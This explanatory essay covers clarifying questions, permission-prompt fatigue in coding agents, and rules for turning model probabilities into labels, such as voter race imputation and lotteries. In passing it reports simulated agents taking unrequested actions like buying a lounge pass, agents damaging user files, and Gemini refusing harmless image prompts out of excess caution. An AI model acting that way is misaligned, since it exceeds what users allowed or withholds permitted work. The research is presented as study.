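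Weighing a question's value against the burden of asking it is an old idea, which *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces to principles that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz published in 1999. The paper also points out that a rule that evaluates one question at a time will miss questions that have little value of their own but lead to a useful second question.

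### Approval without reading

The costs of 10 and 2.5 are invented. Much of the recent evidence on real costs comes from AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many stop to ask permission before they act.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a made-up day. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions, which took them an average of 142 seconds, or only about 8 seconds per prompt. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants allowed 40% of those, so their answers were not very reliable.

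Professional programmers may do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it.

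At that rate, a prompt prevents about a seventh of the harm it would if people always answered correctly, so the possible harm must be about seven times as large to justify showing it. Earlier prompts also seem to make later answers worse, so even a question about a harmless command could lead someone to approve a dangerous one later. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

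Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, which now replaces most prompts with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and those who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but notes that the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Yan's results suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. When a model handled the routine actions and left people just ten prompts, they took longer over each one but allowed 46% of the unrequested actions.

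In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. So did 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents.

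A prompt can also give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt hadn't told the user enough. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever instructions that file contains, but the prompt doesn't show them.

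People pay more attention when they have something concrete to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its permission requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were also less likely to approve several risky kinds of action. A plan describes what users will get, so they can compare it with what they wanted. The question "He or she?" also lets them make this comparison, so the 13.6% greatly understates how well people would choose between two translations.

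### What clarifying questions add

Users do want agents to ask some questions. In the same survey, 57% of developers wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task were more likely to want questions about ambiguity (66%, compared with 40% of the others). The sample was not representative, and people who say they want questions may still find them annoying while they are working.

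Agents already ask users a fair number of questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 instances of Claude Code stopping. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself categorized the reasons, and it isn't possible to tell from the logs whether the questions were necessary.

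Asking users more questions doesn't always lead to better results. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks a question only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of asking. To estimate that improvement, it generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would reply under each guess, and works out what it would do next. On a test of household tasks, its plans met 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions met 44% while asking about five times as many questions, and an assistant that always asked also did somewhat worse. Language models played the users, so the test couldn't show whether real people would get annoyed or give up.

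*CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent ask the user a question only when the answer would change how the finished program behaves. If two readings of a request lead to the same program, the agent doesn't ask which one the user meant. This filter is stricter than a test of uncertainty, because a model can be completely unsure about something that doesn't affect the program's behavior.

On long jobs, the value of asking depends on when the agent asks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information to agents at different points in a task. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, while information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that waited past the midpoint to ask did worse than agents that never asked. Human practice fits this pattern. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang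 and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between freelance programmers and their clients and found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came out in the first quarter of the conversation.

Li and colleagues also had nine leading models question a simulated client and then build the software alone. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed every check on 67 of 100 jobs. Models that scored higher on understanding the client also scored higher on the software they built, with a correlation of 0.89. This correlation doesn't show how much the questions helped, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both.

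The value of one more question also depends on how many the agent has already asked. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told an agent either that its user was waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. With the waiting user, the agent completed more of the work but gained less from each question. A developer can therefore use a sentence of instructions to set how burdensome the agent considers a question, although the agent's view may not match the user's.

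Questions also affect how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke one stated requirement. For example, a recommended lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but take two weeks to arrive, when the instructions specified one.

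| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of people who answered questions thought that doing so took extra effort. The questions also helped recommendations match people's preferences, with people asking for preference-related changes to 11% of recommendations, down from 19%. But people became less careful, especially about the topics they had just discussed. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

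Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people relaxed because the assistant asked them questions or because the recommendation visibly followed their answers. Either way, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a question was worth asking. Someone who has just chosen "she" for a doctor may read the rest of the translation less carefully, so a system that asks should check its own output more thoroughly after the user answers.

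### The cost of not asking

When a machine translator guesses wrong, someone has to fix the text. *What the Harm?* measured this work with 88 people, mostly professional translators, who corrected output from Google Translate. Editing 250 sentences to refer to a woman took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes, compared with 1 hour 8 minutes for a man. People had to change 221 of the sentences for a woman and 64 for a man.

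The gap was wider when the English left gender open. For one set of such sentences, translated into Italian, the feminine versions took professionals 101 minutes longer, or about 24 extra seconds per sentence. If choosing "feminine" or "masculine" took 8 seconds, as each of Yan's prompts did, asking would save time if more than a third of the people described were women. Choosing between two words is probably quicker, and at 2 seconds, asking would save time if more than about 8% were women. In a text about one person, a single question could also replace corrections in many sentences.

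These sentences all needed a gendered form in the translation, so they resemble biographies and job applications more than ordinary text. The estimate also assumes that people notice every error. Someone who can't read Italian won't correct a wrong form and will send or publish the translation under their own name, and editing time doesn't measure the harm that causes.

Automatic scores are little help in estimating these costs. The study compared people's extra effort with a standard measure of gender bias, based on how closely each translation matched feminine and masculine reference versions, and found a correlation of only about −0.19. A company that used such scores to set the rule's cost for a mistake could get that cost badly wrong.

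### Who should do the work

One argument for automation is that users shouldn't have to do work a product could do for them. Yee and colleagues lay out this argument in their study of photo cropping. Platforms handle huge numbers of pictures, and each may need several crops because phones and computers display different shapes. Asking the person who posts a picture to approve every crop would be tedious. They also cite earlier research showing that automatic crops can help viewers find the important part of a picture faster.

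However, saving one person a click can create a bigger problem for someone else. Yee and colleagues worry that an automatic crop can change what a post seems to mean, in ways that neither the person who posted it nor the people in the picture chose. In translation, the problem can be financial. *What the Harm?* priced the editing of about 5,600 words under a scheme that charges more for heavier editing. The masculine version came to €177.30 and the feminine one to €202.63. Under a flat price per word, both customers pay €177.30, and the translator does the extra work on the feminine version unpaid.

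Much of the disagreement is about whose harm to count in L. Suppose a wrong pronoun does 3 units of harm to the person translating and 7 to the person described. Under the same rule, at 60/40, a company that counts both gets 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than 2.5, so it should ask, while a company that counts only its own user gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and never asks.

The objection to asking users is strongest when they have already supplied the information. Some of the English sentences in *What the Harm?* stated the person's gender, yet the feminine versions still took 36% longer to correct than the masculine ones. Asking "he or she?" in those cases would make users repeat themselves to make up for a poor translation, and the developer should improve the model instead. But "o bir doktor" doesn't state the doctor's gender, and asking the user is often the easiest way to find out.

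### Ways to ask less often

The simplest compromise is to ask only when the top answers are close, as Twitter's researchers suggested for photo crops. The rule does this automatically, because the top answer has a high chance of being wrong when another is close to it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has an automatic reviewer that returns some blocked actions to the user, and reports that about 7% of chats include at least one such interruption. Fewer requests can also free people's attention for harder cases, as they did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But if a translation model wrongly assigns a 99% probability to every mechanic being a man, users will never be prompted to choose a mechanic's gender.

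Another option is to show a default and let the user correct it. Under a behavior rule quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), an assistant should do this for trivial matters by stating its assumption instead of asking. The exception is for mistakes that are hard to undo, such as sending a text meant for a spouse to an ex. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested ambiguous questions with simulated users and found that asking first often brought no benefit when the users could easily correct an answer.

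Corrections change the calculation. If a user notices a mistake with probability s and fixes it at cost k, a simplified version of their comparison gives the expected cost of showing a default as

(1 − p) × [s × k + (1 − s) × L]

In the 60/40 case, a mistake costs 10, a question 2.5 and a correction 3. If users notice 90% of mistakes, the default costs 0.4 × (2.7 + 1) = 1.48, and the system shouldn't ask. If they notice only half, it costs 0.4 × (1.5 + 5) = 2.6, and asking is slightly better. Half is a plausible guess. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who hadn't answered any questions later said they had noticed 50% of the planted faults, even though the requirements were on the screen beside the recommendation.

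Showing an alternative helps only if people notice that the default is wrong. If she reads Spanish, a woman would probably notice a masculine ending in a Spanish text about herself.

How firmly people stick to a default seems to depend on how much it bothers them. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default. According to Anthropic's logs, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Even these experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions. They also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners, so at least some had switched from approving each step to watching the work.

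Other figures show that people readily abandon defaults. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Anthropic's figures don't include anyone who left the product because of the prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 27% usually kept the model their tool selected. But these people use the same tool for hours and know what else it offers. Someone translating a single sentence has less reason to look for another version, so a default probably steers them more strongly.

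A system can also remember a choice, so one question can cover many cases. Yan tested this with a group of 35 who set standing rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including setting the rules, was 129 seconds compared with 142 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

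The rules didn't make people safer either. The share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group that set rules than in the group that approved each action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The reason for the difference is unclear, because Yan recruited some of the group that set rules later than the others and the designs differed in several ways. Having already set rules may have made people feel protected.

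Remembered choices can also be too broad. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A translation tool could make the same mistake with pronouns. Remembering that a user's own doctor is a woman saves that user a question in every later message about her, but if the tool remembers "she" for doctors in general, it will make every doctor in that user's translations a woman.

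## Decision rules for cases where nobody can be asked

A company that sells a voter file can't ask 261 million people their race, and a historian working from old records has nobody left to ask. Both can keep the model's probabilities or convert them into labels with a rule other than argmax.

### Keeping the probabilities

Dong and colleagues recommend skipping discretisation whenever the task allows. Many tasks need only a total, and a weighted count gives one without labelling anybody. A voter with a 40% chance of being Black adds 0.4 to the count of Black voters and 0.6 to the count of everyone else. For the 1,000 voters in the earlier example, the count of Black voters is 600 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.8 = 260, while the argmax rule labelled only 100 people Black.

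The same method can estimate turnout. Adding up the probabilities of only those who voted gives

estimated votes cast by Black voters = sum of q(Black, x) over everyone who voted

This is how Dong and colleagues nearly reproduced the turnout figures based on self-reported race. But the estimate is right only if the probabilities are right among the people who voted, and calibration across the whole electorate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that, of the 300 voters with a 40% chance of being Black, 70% of the 120 Black voters and 40% of the 180 others turned out. Together they cast 84 + 72 = 156 votes. The weighted count assigns 0.4 × 156, or about 62, of those votes to Black voters, who cast 84.

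Among those who voted, 54% were Black, which the model's 40% doesn't reflect. The argmax labels would be even less accurate, because they would count no votes from Black voters in this group. A weighted count is therefore enough when the question is about totals and the probabilities are calibrated within each group the researcher compares. Researchers can check this calibration against self-reported race for a sample of each group.

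Probabilities also make better training data than labels. Carpenter (2023), in *Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set*, gives the example of an X-ray on which three of five dentists see a cavity. A model that accounts for each dentist's accuracy might estimate an 85% chance of a cavity. A developer could train a new classifier on the label "cavity", on a label drawn at random with an 85% chance of "cavity", or on the 85% probability itself.

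Carpenter simulated this choice 32 times with 1,024 cases each, and measured how far the classifier's parameters were from the true ones. The average squared error was 15.1 with the most probable labels, 4.9 with random labels and 2.2 with the probabilities. The three approaches differed much less in their predictions for new cases. The simulation used exact probabilities, which no real project has, although a related method still worked well when Carpenter added noise to them.

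Dong and colleagues note that much analysis software is designed for one label per person, and they encourage developers to let it accept probabilities. Other tasks need a definite decision even if the software accepts probabilities. For example, a campaign has to decide whether to send someone a leaflet, and a translator has to decide whether to write "he".

### Threshold and sampling rules

A threshold rule labels a case only when its most likely label is probable enough. With a threshold of 85%, the rule labels the 600 voters who have a 10% chance of being Black as "not Black", which has a 90% chance of being right for each of them. The other 400 voters, who include 200 of the 260 Black voters, get no label. Accuracy among the labelled voters is 90%, up from 80% under the argmax rule, but nobody is labelled Black.

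The sampling rule draws each label at random according to the probabilities. Of the 300 voters at 40%, about 120 get the label "Black". The expected total is 260, so the rule doesn't skew the total on average, although a single run would typically give between 237 and 283.

The cost is accuracy. A voter at 40% gets the right label with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, compared with 60% under the argmax rule. In general,

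expected accuracy of the sampling rule = average of Σ q(y, x)²

which here is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 71.6%.

Much of that loss is avoidable. Among voters with a 10% chance of being Black, the rule labels about 60 "Black", and about 54 of those labels are wrong. Among voters with an 80% chance, it labels about 20 "not Black", and about 16 of those are wrong. Swapping labels between the two groups would remove many of these errors without changing the totals.

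### Matching a whole batch

The matching rule makes every such swap by choosing all the labels together. It assigns the 260 "Black" labels where they reduce accuracy the least. All 100 voters at 80% get one, and so do 160 of the 300 voters at 40%. The expected number of correct labels is 540 + 80 + 64 + 84 = 768.

| Rule | Voters labelled | "Black" labels | Expected accuracy | Black voters labelled correctly, out of 260 |
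|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Threshold at 85% | 600 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Sampling | 1,000 | about 260 | 71.6% | 118 |
| Matching | 1,000 | 260 | 76.8% | 144 |

Dong and colleagues treat matching as one setting of a more general rule, which lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up. It picks the set of labels that maximises

γ × (average of q(ŷ, x)) + (1 − γ) × fidelity

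The average is the model's expected accuracy. Fidelity is minus the sum of the gaps between each answer's share of the labels and its share in the reference distribution, so a perfect match scores zero. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, only accuracy counts, which gives the argmax rule. As γ approaches 0, the rule becomes the matching rule, which gets as close as possible to the reference distribution and uses accuracy only to choose among equally close solutions.

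The weight sets a limit on which labels can change. Moving one of N labels from an overcounted answer to an undercounted one narrows two gaps by 1/N each, so fidelity rises by 2/N. Expected accuracy falls by d/N, where d is the difference between the two answers' probabilities. The change is worth making if

γ × d < 2 × (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, the rule can relabel a voter only if the difference d between the voter's two probabilities is below about 0.22. The voters at 40% have a difference of 0.2, so the rule relabels 160 of them and matches the target exactly. When γ is 0.95, the limit drops to about 0.11 and every voter keeps the label the argmax rule assigned. The voters at 10% have a difference of 0.8, so the rule would not relabel them at any γ above about 0.71.

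Solving this for millions of people at once can take too much computation, so Dong and colleagues worked in batches of about 10,000. To reduce computation further, they also tried solving just one batch, then training a simple classifier to predict each voter's matched label from that voter's probabilities. The classifier could then label everyone else one at a time. About 99% of its labels were the same as those from matching. In effect, it learns new cutoffs, so it might label a voter "Black" at 42% even if "white" is slightly more probable.

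### The comparison in North Carolina

All these rules were tested on the North Carolina voter records, using the same probabilities. The last two columns below show the sum of the gaps for the five racial and ethnic groups, in percentage points. Half of each sum is the share of labels that would have to change for the totals to match.

| Rule | Voters labelled | Accuracy | Gap from the true shares | Gap from the aggregate posterior |
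|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | 84.4% | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| Threshold at 80% | 67.9% | 92.8% | 35.2 | 29.3 |
| Sampling | 100% | 77.6% | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Matching | 100% | 84.1% | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Matching, learned version | 100% | 84.1% | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Matching within each county | 100% | 83.4% | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| General rule with γ = 0.9 | 100% | 84.6% | 7.9 | 1.9 |

Matching halved the gap from the true shares and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The remaining 7.4-point gap comes from errors in the vendor's probabilities. Matching the labels to the true statewide shares instead eliminated the gap, and accuracy was still 84.1%.

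The threshold rule's 92.8% is misleading because the rule assigns the same labels as the argmax rule but leaves out the 32.1% of voters who are hardest to label. The argmax rule would have labeled about two thirds of those voters correctly. Black voters made up 22.7% of the electorate, but only 8% of the threshold rule's labels were "Black".

Sampling reached the same totals as matching but assigned labels to the wrong people far more often. According to the *Supplementary Material*, sampling missed 47% of Black voters, compared with 42% for the argmax rule and 36% for matching. However, matching gave 8% of white voters another group's label, up from 5%.

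Chatbots often use a compromise called top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely options. With k set to two, accuracy in North Carolina rose only to 78.7%, and the estimated number of Native American voters went from 64% too high to 13% too low. A very small group is rarely one of the two most likely answers for any person, so top-k sampling brings back some of the argmax rule's skew.

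The general rule with a weight of 0.9 was slightly more accurate than the argmax rule. The vendor's model underestimates how many voters are Black, so relabelling the closest cases as Black probably corrected more errors than it caused. If the model's probabilities were the best available, we wouldn't expect the general rule to be more accurate.

Matching the state's totals doesn't guarantee sensible results in each county. The rule could assign most of its extra "Black" labels in counties with large Black populations and label almost everyone in other counties white. Matching each county's totals separately prevents this but lowers accuracy by another 0.7 points.

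Matching loses more accuracy as the groups get smaller. If the campaign in the example matched its three groups of voters separately, it would have to label as "Black" 60 of the 600 voters with a 10% probability of being Black, and as "not Black" 20 of the 100 with an 80% probability. Accuracy would fall to 71.6%, the same as with sampling. But sampling also gets the share right on average in every group for which the probabilities are correct, including groups nobody thought to check. Dong and colleagues give the example of Black people who drive a particular type of car, and think sampling may suit audits where accuracy about such groups matters more than accuracy about individuals.

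### Why joint rules do better

Dong and colleagues' second theorem explains why sampling does worse than matching. One rule beats another if it is at least as good on both expected accuracy and fidelity to the target, and better on one of them. The theorem assumes the best possible probabilities for the information available, and more cases than possible answers. Under these assumptions, the argmax rule has the highest expected accuracy, and every other rule that labels each case separately can be beaten by a rule that labels the cases jointly. The only exception is a trivial target that assigns no cases to the most likely answer.

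Swapping labels between voters shows why this is true of sampling. In the voter example, swapping the 20 "not Black" labels among voters at 80% with 20 of the "Black" labels among voters at 10% adds 1.4 expected correct labels per swap, or 28 in all. Then swapping the 40 remaining "Black" labels among voters at 10% with "not Black" labels among voters at 40% adds 0.6 per swap, or 24 in all. The swaps raise the expected number of correct labels from 716 to 768 without changing the total number of "Black" or "not Black" labels.

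A fixed cutoff is harder to improve on. Suppose a rule labels everyone above 35% "Black". If every voter in a batch fell between 35% and 50%, the rule would label them all "Black", although "not Black" is the better guess for each. Changing one label would improve both accuracy and the totals. Such a batch is possible, so the rule isn't optimal. But if 5% of voters fall in that range, the chance that even ten random voters all do is about one in ten trillion. The proof therefore shows that a joint rule is better, but not that it is much better.

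The learned version of matching labels each voter separately, so the theorem applies to it too. It still comes close because cutoffs that work for one large batch also work for the next, as long as the mix of voters stays similar and their probabilities are well spread out. It would fail with the 1,000 voters in the example because any cutoff gives the label "Black" to either all 300 voters at 40% or none of them, making the total 400 or 100 instead of 260.

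### When matching makes things worse

Matching to the aggregate posterior relies on the model's totals, so it is a mistake if those totals are badly wrong. The *Supplementary Material* also reports tests of matching on the three sets of probabilities from public records, two from BISG and one from a newer method called raking.

| Source of the probabilities | Argmax: accuracy | Argmax: gap from the true shares | Matching: accuracy | Matching: gap from the true shares |
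|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, using voter records | 77.4% | 21.0 | 75.1% | 6.1 |
| BISG, using the census | 76.9% | 5.3 | 73.9% | 11.8 |
| Raking | 76.8% | 8.2 | 73.0% | 14.4 |

With the last two sets, the argmax rule had partly offset an undercount of white voters, and matching removed that correction. Even with the first set, matching lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so the tiny loss in the commercial file isn't typical. Matching to the true shares instead gave 75.9% accuracy and no gap with all three sets. A vendor with a trustworthy outside total, such as a census figure for the same population, should use that as the target.

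Matching can also treat identical people differently. In the voter example, 160 of the 300 voters at 40% get the label "Black" and 140 don't, and nothing about them explains the difference. A voter's label can also change because the campaign adds other people to the batch. That does little harm if the labels are only used for a count, but it would be hard to defend to someone who lost a benefit because of it.

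A single translation request has no batch of outputs to match to the target shares. If the shares for a sentence are 60% "he" and 40% "she", the closest single output is "he", so matching gives the same result as the argmax rule. A translation service could keep a running tally across requests and print "she" whenever its share fell below 40%, but then the doctor's gender in one person's text would depend on what other users had translated that day.

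Matching suits recommendations better, because one person gets a whole batch of films. The *Supplementary Material* credits a 2018 paper by Steck with the idea of "calibrated" recommendations, whose mix reflects the viewer's tastes. A viewer whose taste is 70% horror and 30% comedy would get seven horror films and three comedies in a list of ten. Later researchers formulated this as optimisation problems much like the one for voters.

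For recommendations, matching need not make the viewer worse off. Suppose this viewer wants horror on 70% of evenings and comedy on the rest. A list of ten horror films has nothing suitable on 30% of evenings, while the mixed list always has something. The argmax rule's advantage in accuracy disappears because the viewer chooses from the list and needs only one suitable film.

### Choosing the target shares

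A matching rule needs a reference distribution, and no calculation can determine which one is right. For pictures of doctors, the share of women could follow the model's own estimate, the medical profession in the user's country, the profession worldwide, or an even split. These options give different pictures, and each is defensible for some purpose.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompts that specify a target distribution from prompts that leave it open, because the two need different tests. If a prompt asks for heads 70% of the time, any other share is an error. A question such as "What book should I read next?" has many valid answers, so a tester has to choose a reference distribution before measuring skew. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are only as reliable as that choice.

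A target can fit some requests badly. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's feature for creating images of people, three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts about particular historical settings, and some images were inaccurate or offensive. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

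Raghavan doesn't describe the tuning, so it's unclear whether it changed the model's probabilities or something later in the process. A matching rule can easily cause the same failure. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts ask for a picture of a man and 20 leave the gender open. If the rule requires half the pictures to show women, there must be 50 pictures of women. Only 20 can come from the open prompts, so 30 people who asked for a man would get a woman.

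Applying the target only to open prompts avoids this, but the system must then recognise which prompts are open, as Google's translator did with Turkish sentences. A weight such as 0.9 also gives some protection because it changes only close cases, but this works only if the model is rightly confident about the prompts that determine the answer.

### Where chance is useful and where it is fair

The argument for random draws is strongest when only the average matters, as in *Randomized gates eliminate bias in sort-seq assays* (Trippe, Huang and colleagues, 2022), where each case is a yeast cell. Biologists prepare many groups of cells, with a different protein in each group. They want to know how brightly each group glows on average, which can show how strongly its protein binds to a target. A machine measures each cell and drops it into one of a few tubes, and the biologists then count how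 many cells from each group landed in each tube.

Fixed cutoffs lose detail in the same way argmax labels do. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 10, and the machine sorts cells below 5 into the first tube. If every cell in one group measures 3 and every cell in another measures 1, both groups end up entirely in that tube. They get the same estimate, 2.5, however many cells the machine sorts.

Trippe and colleagues instead send a cell with brightness f to the second tube with probability

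(f − L) / (U − L)

where L and U are the lowest and highest possible brightness. Of the cells that measure 3, about 30% now go to the second tube, and of those that measure 1, about 10%. Multiplying a group's share in the second tube by U − L and adding L gives an estimate of its average brightness. The researchers prove that this estimate has no bias if all the measurements lie between L and U. With 400 cells per group, its margin of error is at most 5% of the range either way.

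Existing machines couldn't sort at random, so the researchers approximated random sorting by moving the cutoff 20 times while sorting a million cells. The results largely agreed with separate measurements for three of the four proteins tested. The fourth estimate was too low, possibly because that protein had started to detach from its target. Fixed cutoffs can still do better for a group that lies near the middle of a tube's range, but nobody knows in advance which groups those are.

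In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that chance can also be the fairer way to treat people, who, unlike cells being sorted into tubes, have something to lose from a wrong decision. They discuss goods that can't go to everyone who deserves them, such as organs, job interviews and places on training programs. Organisations increasingly score the candidates with a model and give everything to the highest scorers.

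Their argument uses the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something owed to a person as a matter of fairness. Imagine two patients who need the same kidney, with survival chances of 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first patient treats the second one's claim as if it were worth nothing. Broome's answer is a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim:

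chance of being drawn next = own claim / sum of all remaining claims

The second patient then has a 49% chance of getting the kidney, and Broome considers a fair chance the next best thing to the good itself.

Jain and colleagues also worry that the same people will be rejected everywhere. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software. If ten employers ranked the same applicants with one model and interviewed the top quarter, the same 75% would get no interviews. If each employer instead picked a quarter of the applicants in its own lottery with equal chances, only about 6% would get no interviews. With weighted lotteries, the share would be between the two.

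The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims are very unequal. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1% chance, the lottery will occasionally give it to the patient who is almost certain to die. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims succeed automatically and only those near the cutoff enter the draw.

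One test of this used Swiss records from 2003 to find people who would stay unemployed for at least a year without help. In the data, 44% of people did. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 63.3% did, so long-term unemployment was far from certain even for them. Giving half of the places to the people with the highest scores and drawing the rest from people near the cutoff lowered the share among those selected by only 0.8 percentage points.

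Another version retrained the model 11 times on random halves of the data. People whom every copy selected got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many copies had selected them. With one type of model, about a third of the places went by lottery, and predictive success fell by 0.2 points. These results show that a lottery near the cutoff lowers predictive success only slightly. They can't show whether the training would have helped the people given places, because the researchers used only records of people who had received none.

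Someone who loses a random draw learns nothing about how to do better next time and has no reasoning to challenge. This objection is weak for near ties, since a gap between 51% and 49% explains the decision no better. It is stronger when each person is owed a judgment on their own case. This is why Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how it compares with anyone else's.

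The argument from claims doesn't extend to labels either, because a translation isn't a scarce good. Drawing "he" or "she" at random gives the right pronoun 52% of the time instead of 60%. If a system drew separately for each of five sentences about one doctor, the doctor would have the same gender throughout only 9% of the time. Drawing once per text would keep the gender consistent, but the user still couldn't predict which one the doctor would get.

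### Getting fair draws from a language model

A language model is often a poor source of random draws. It usually picks its words partly at random, but the probabilities it uses often don't match those it was told to follow. Asked for a 70/30 split, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 attempts. Hu and colleagues summarize the research as showing that a model can describe probability but can't make choices that follow it.

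Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, show the harm this can do when a model acts as an agent. They told three of Google's Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. If a guard follows those instructions, even an attacker who knows the pattern can succeed at most 75% of the time. But the models inspected some servers so much more often than others that an attacker who chose the least inspected one would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

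In their tests on simpler tasks, such as picking a digit, changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. Showing a model all of its earlier draws helped it spread its choices evenly, but it then repeated itself less often than chance would predict. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When models had to produce each number in a separate conversation, 10 of 11 failed every test. They did better when producing numbers in batches, which the paper attributes to having the earlier numbers in context. This helps little in a product whose users each ask once, because the model doesn't have its earlier answers to other users in context.

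Randomness from outside the model works better. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a random number in the prompt into a draw from the requested distribution, though this can fail when the conversion is complicated. For a 60/40 choice, a program could supply a random number between 0 and 1 and tell the model to write "he" if the number is below 0.6.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) adapts an older technique called rejection sampling. To get heads 70% of the time from a fair coin, you keep every head but only three in seven tails, and flip again whenever you discard one. In the paper, the model receives a proposed result and a description of the starting and target distributions, then accepts or rejects the result. That choice still has to be partly random, but the results were less biased than when the model generated the coin flips itself.

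For a short list of answers, the most reliable method is to have the model estimate the probability of each answer and have ordinary software pick one at random according to those probabilities. This can work for longer texts too if the software first draws the detail that matters. For a manager whose gender the user left open, it could draw "woman" and then prompt the model for a story about a female manager, much as Google's translator used a marker to request a feminine version. The draw follows the model's estimates exactly, so it also reproduces any error in them. GPT-4o's estimates of how Americans would answer survey questions, for example, were off by 22%.
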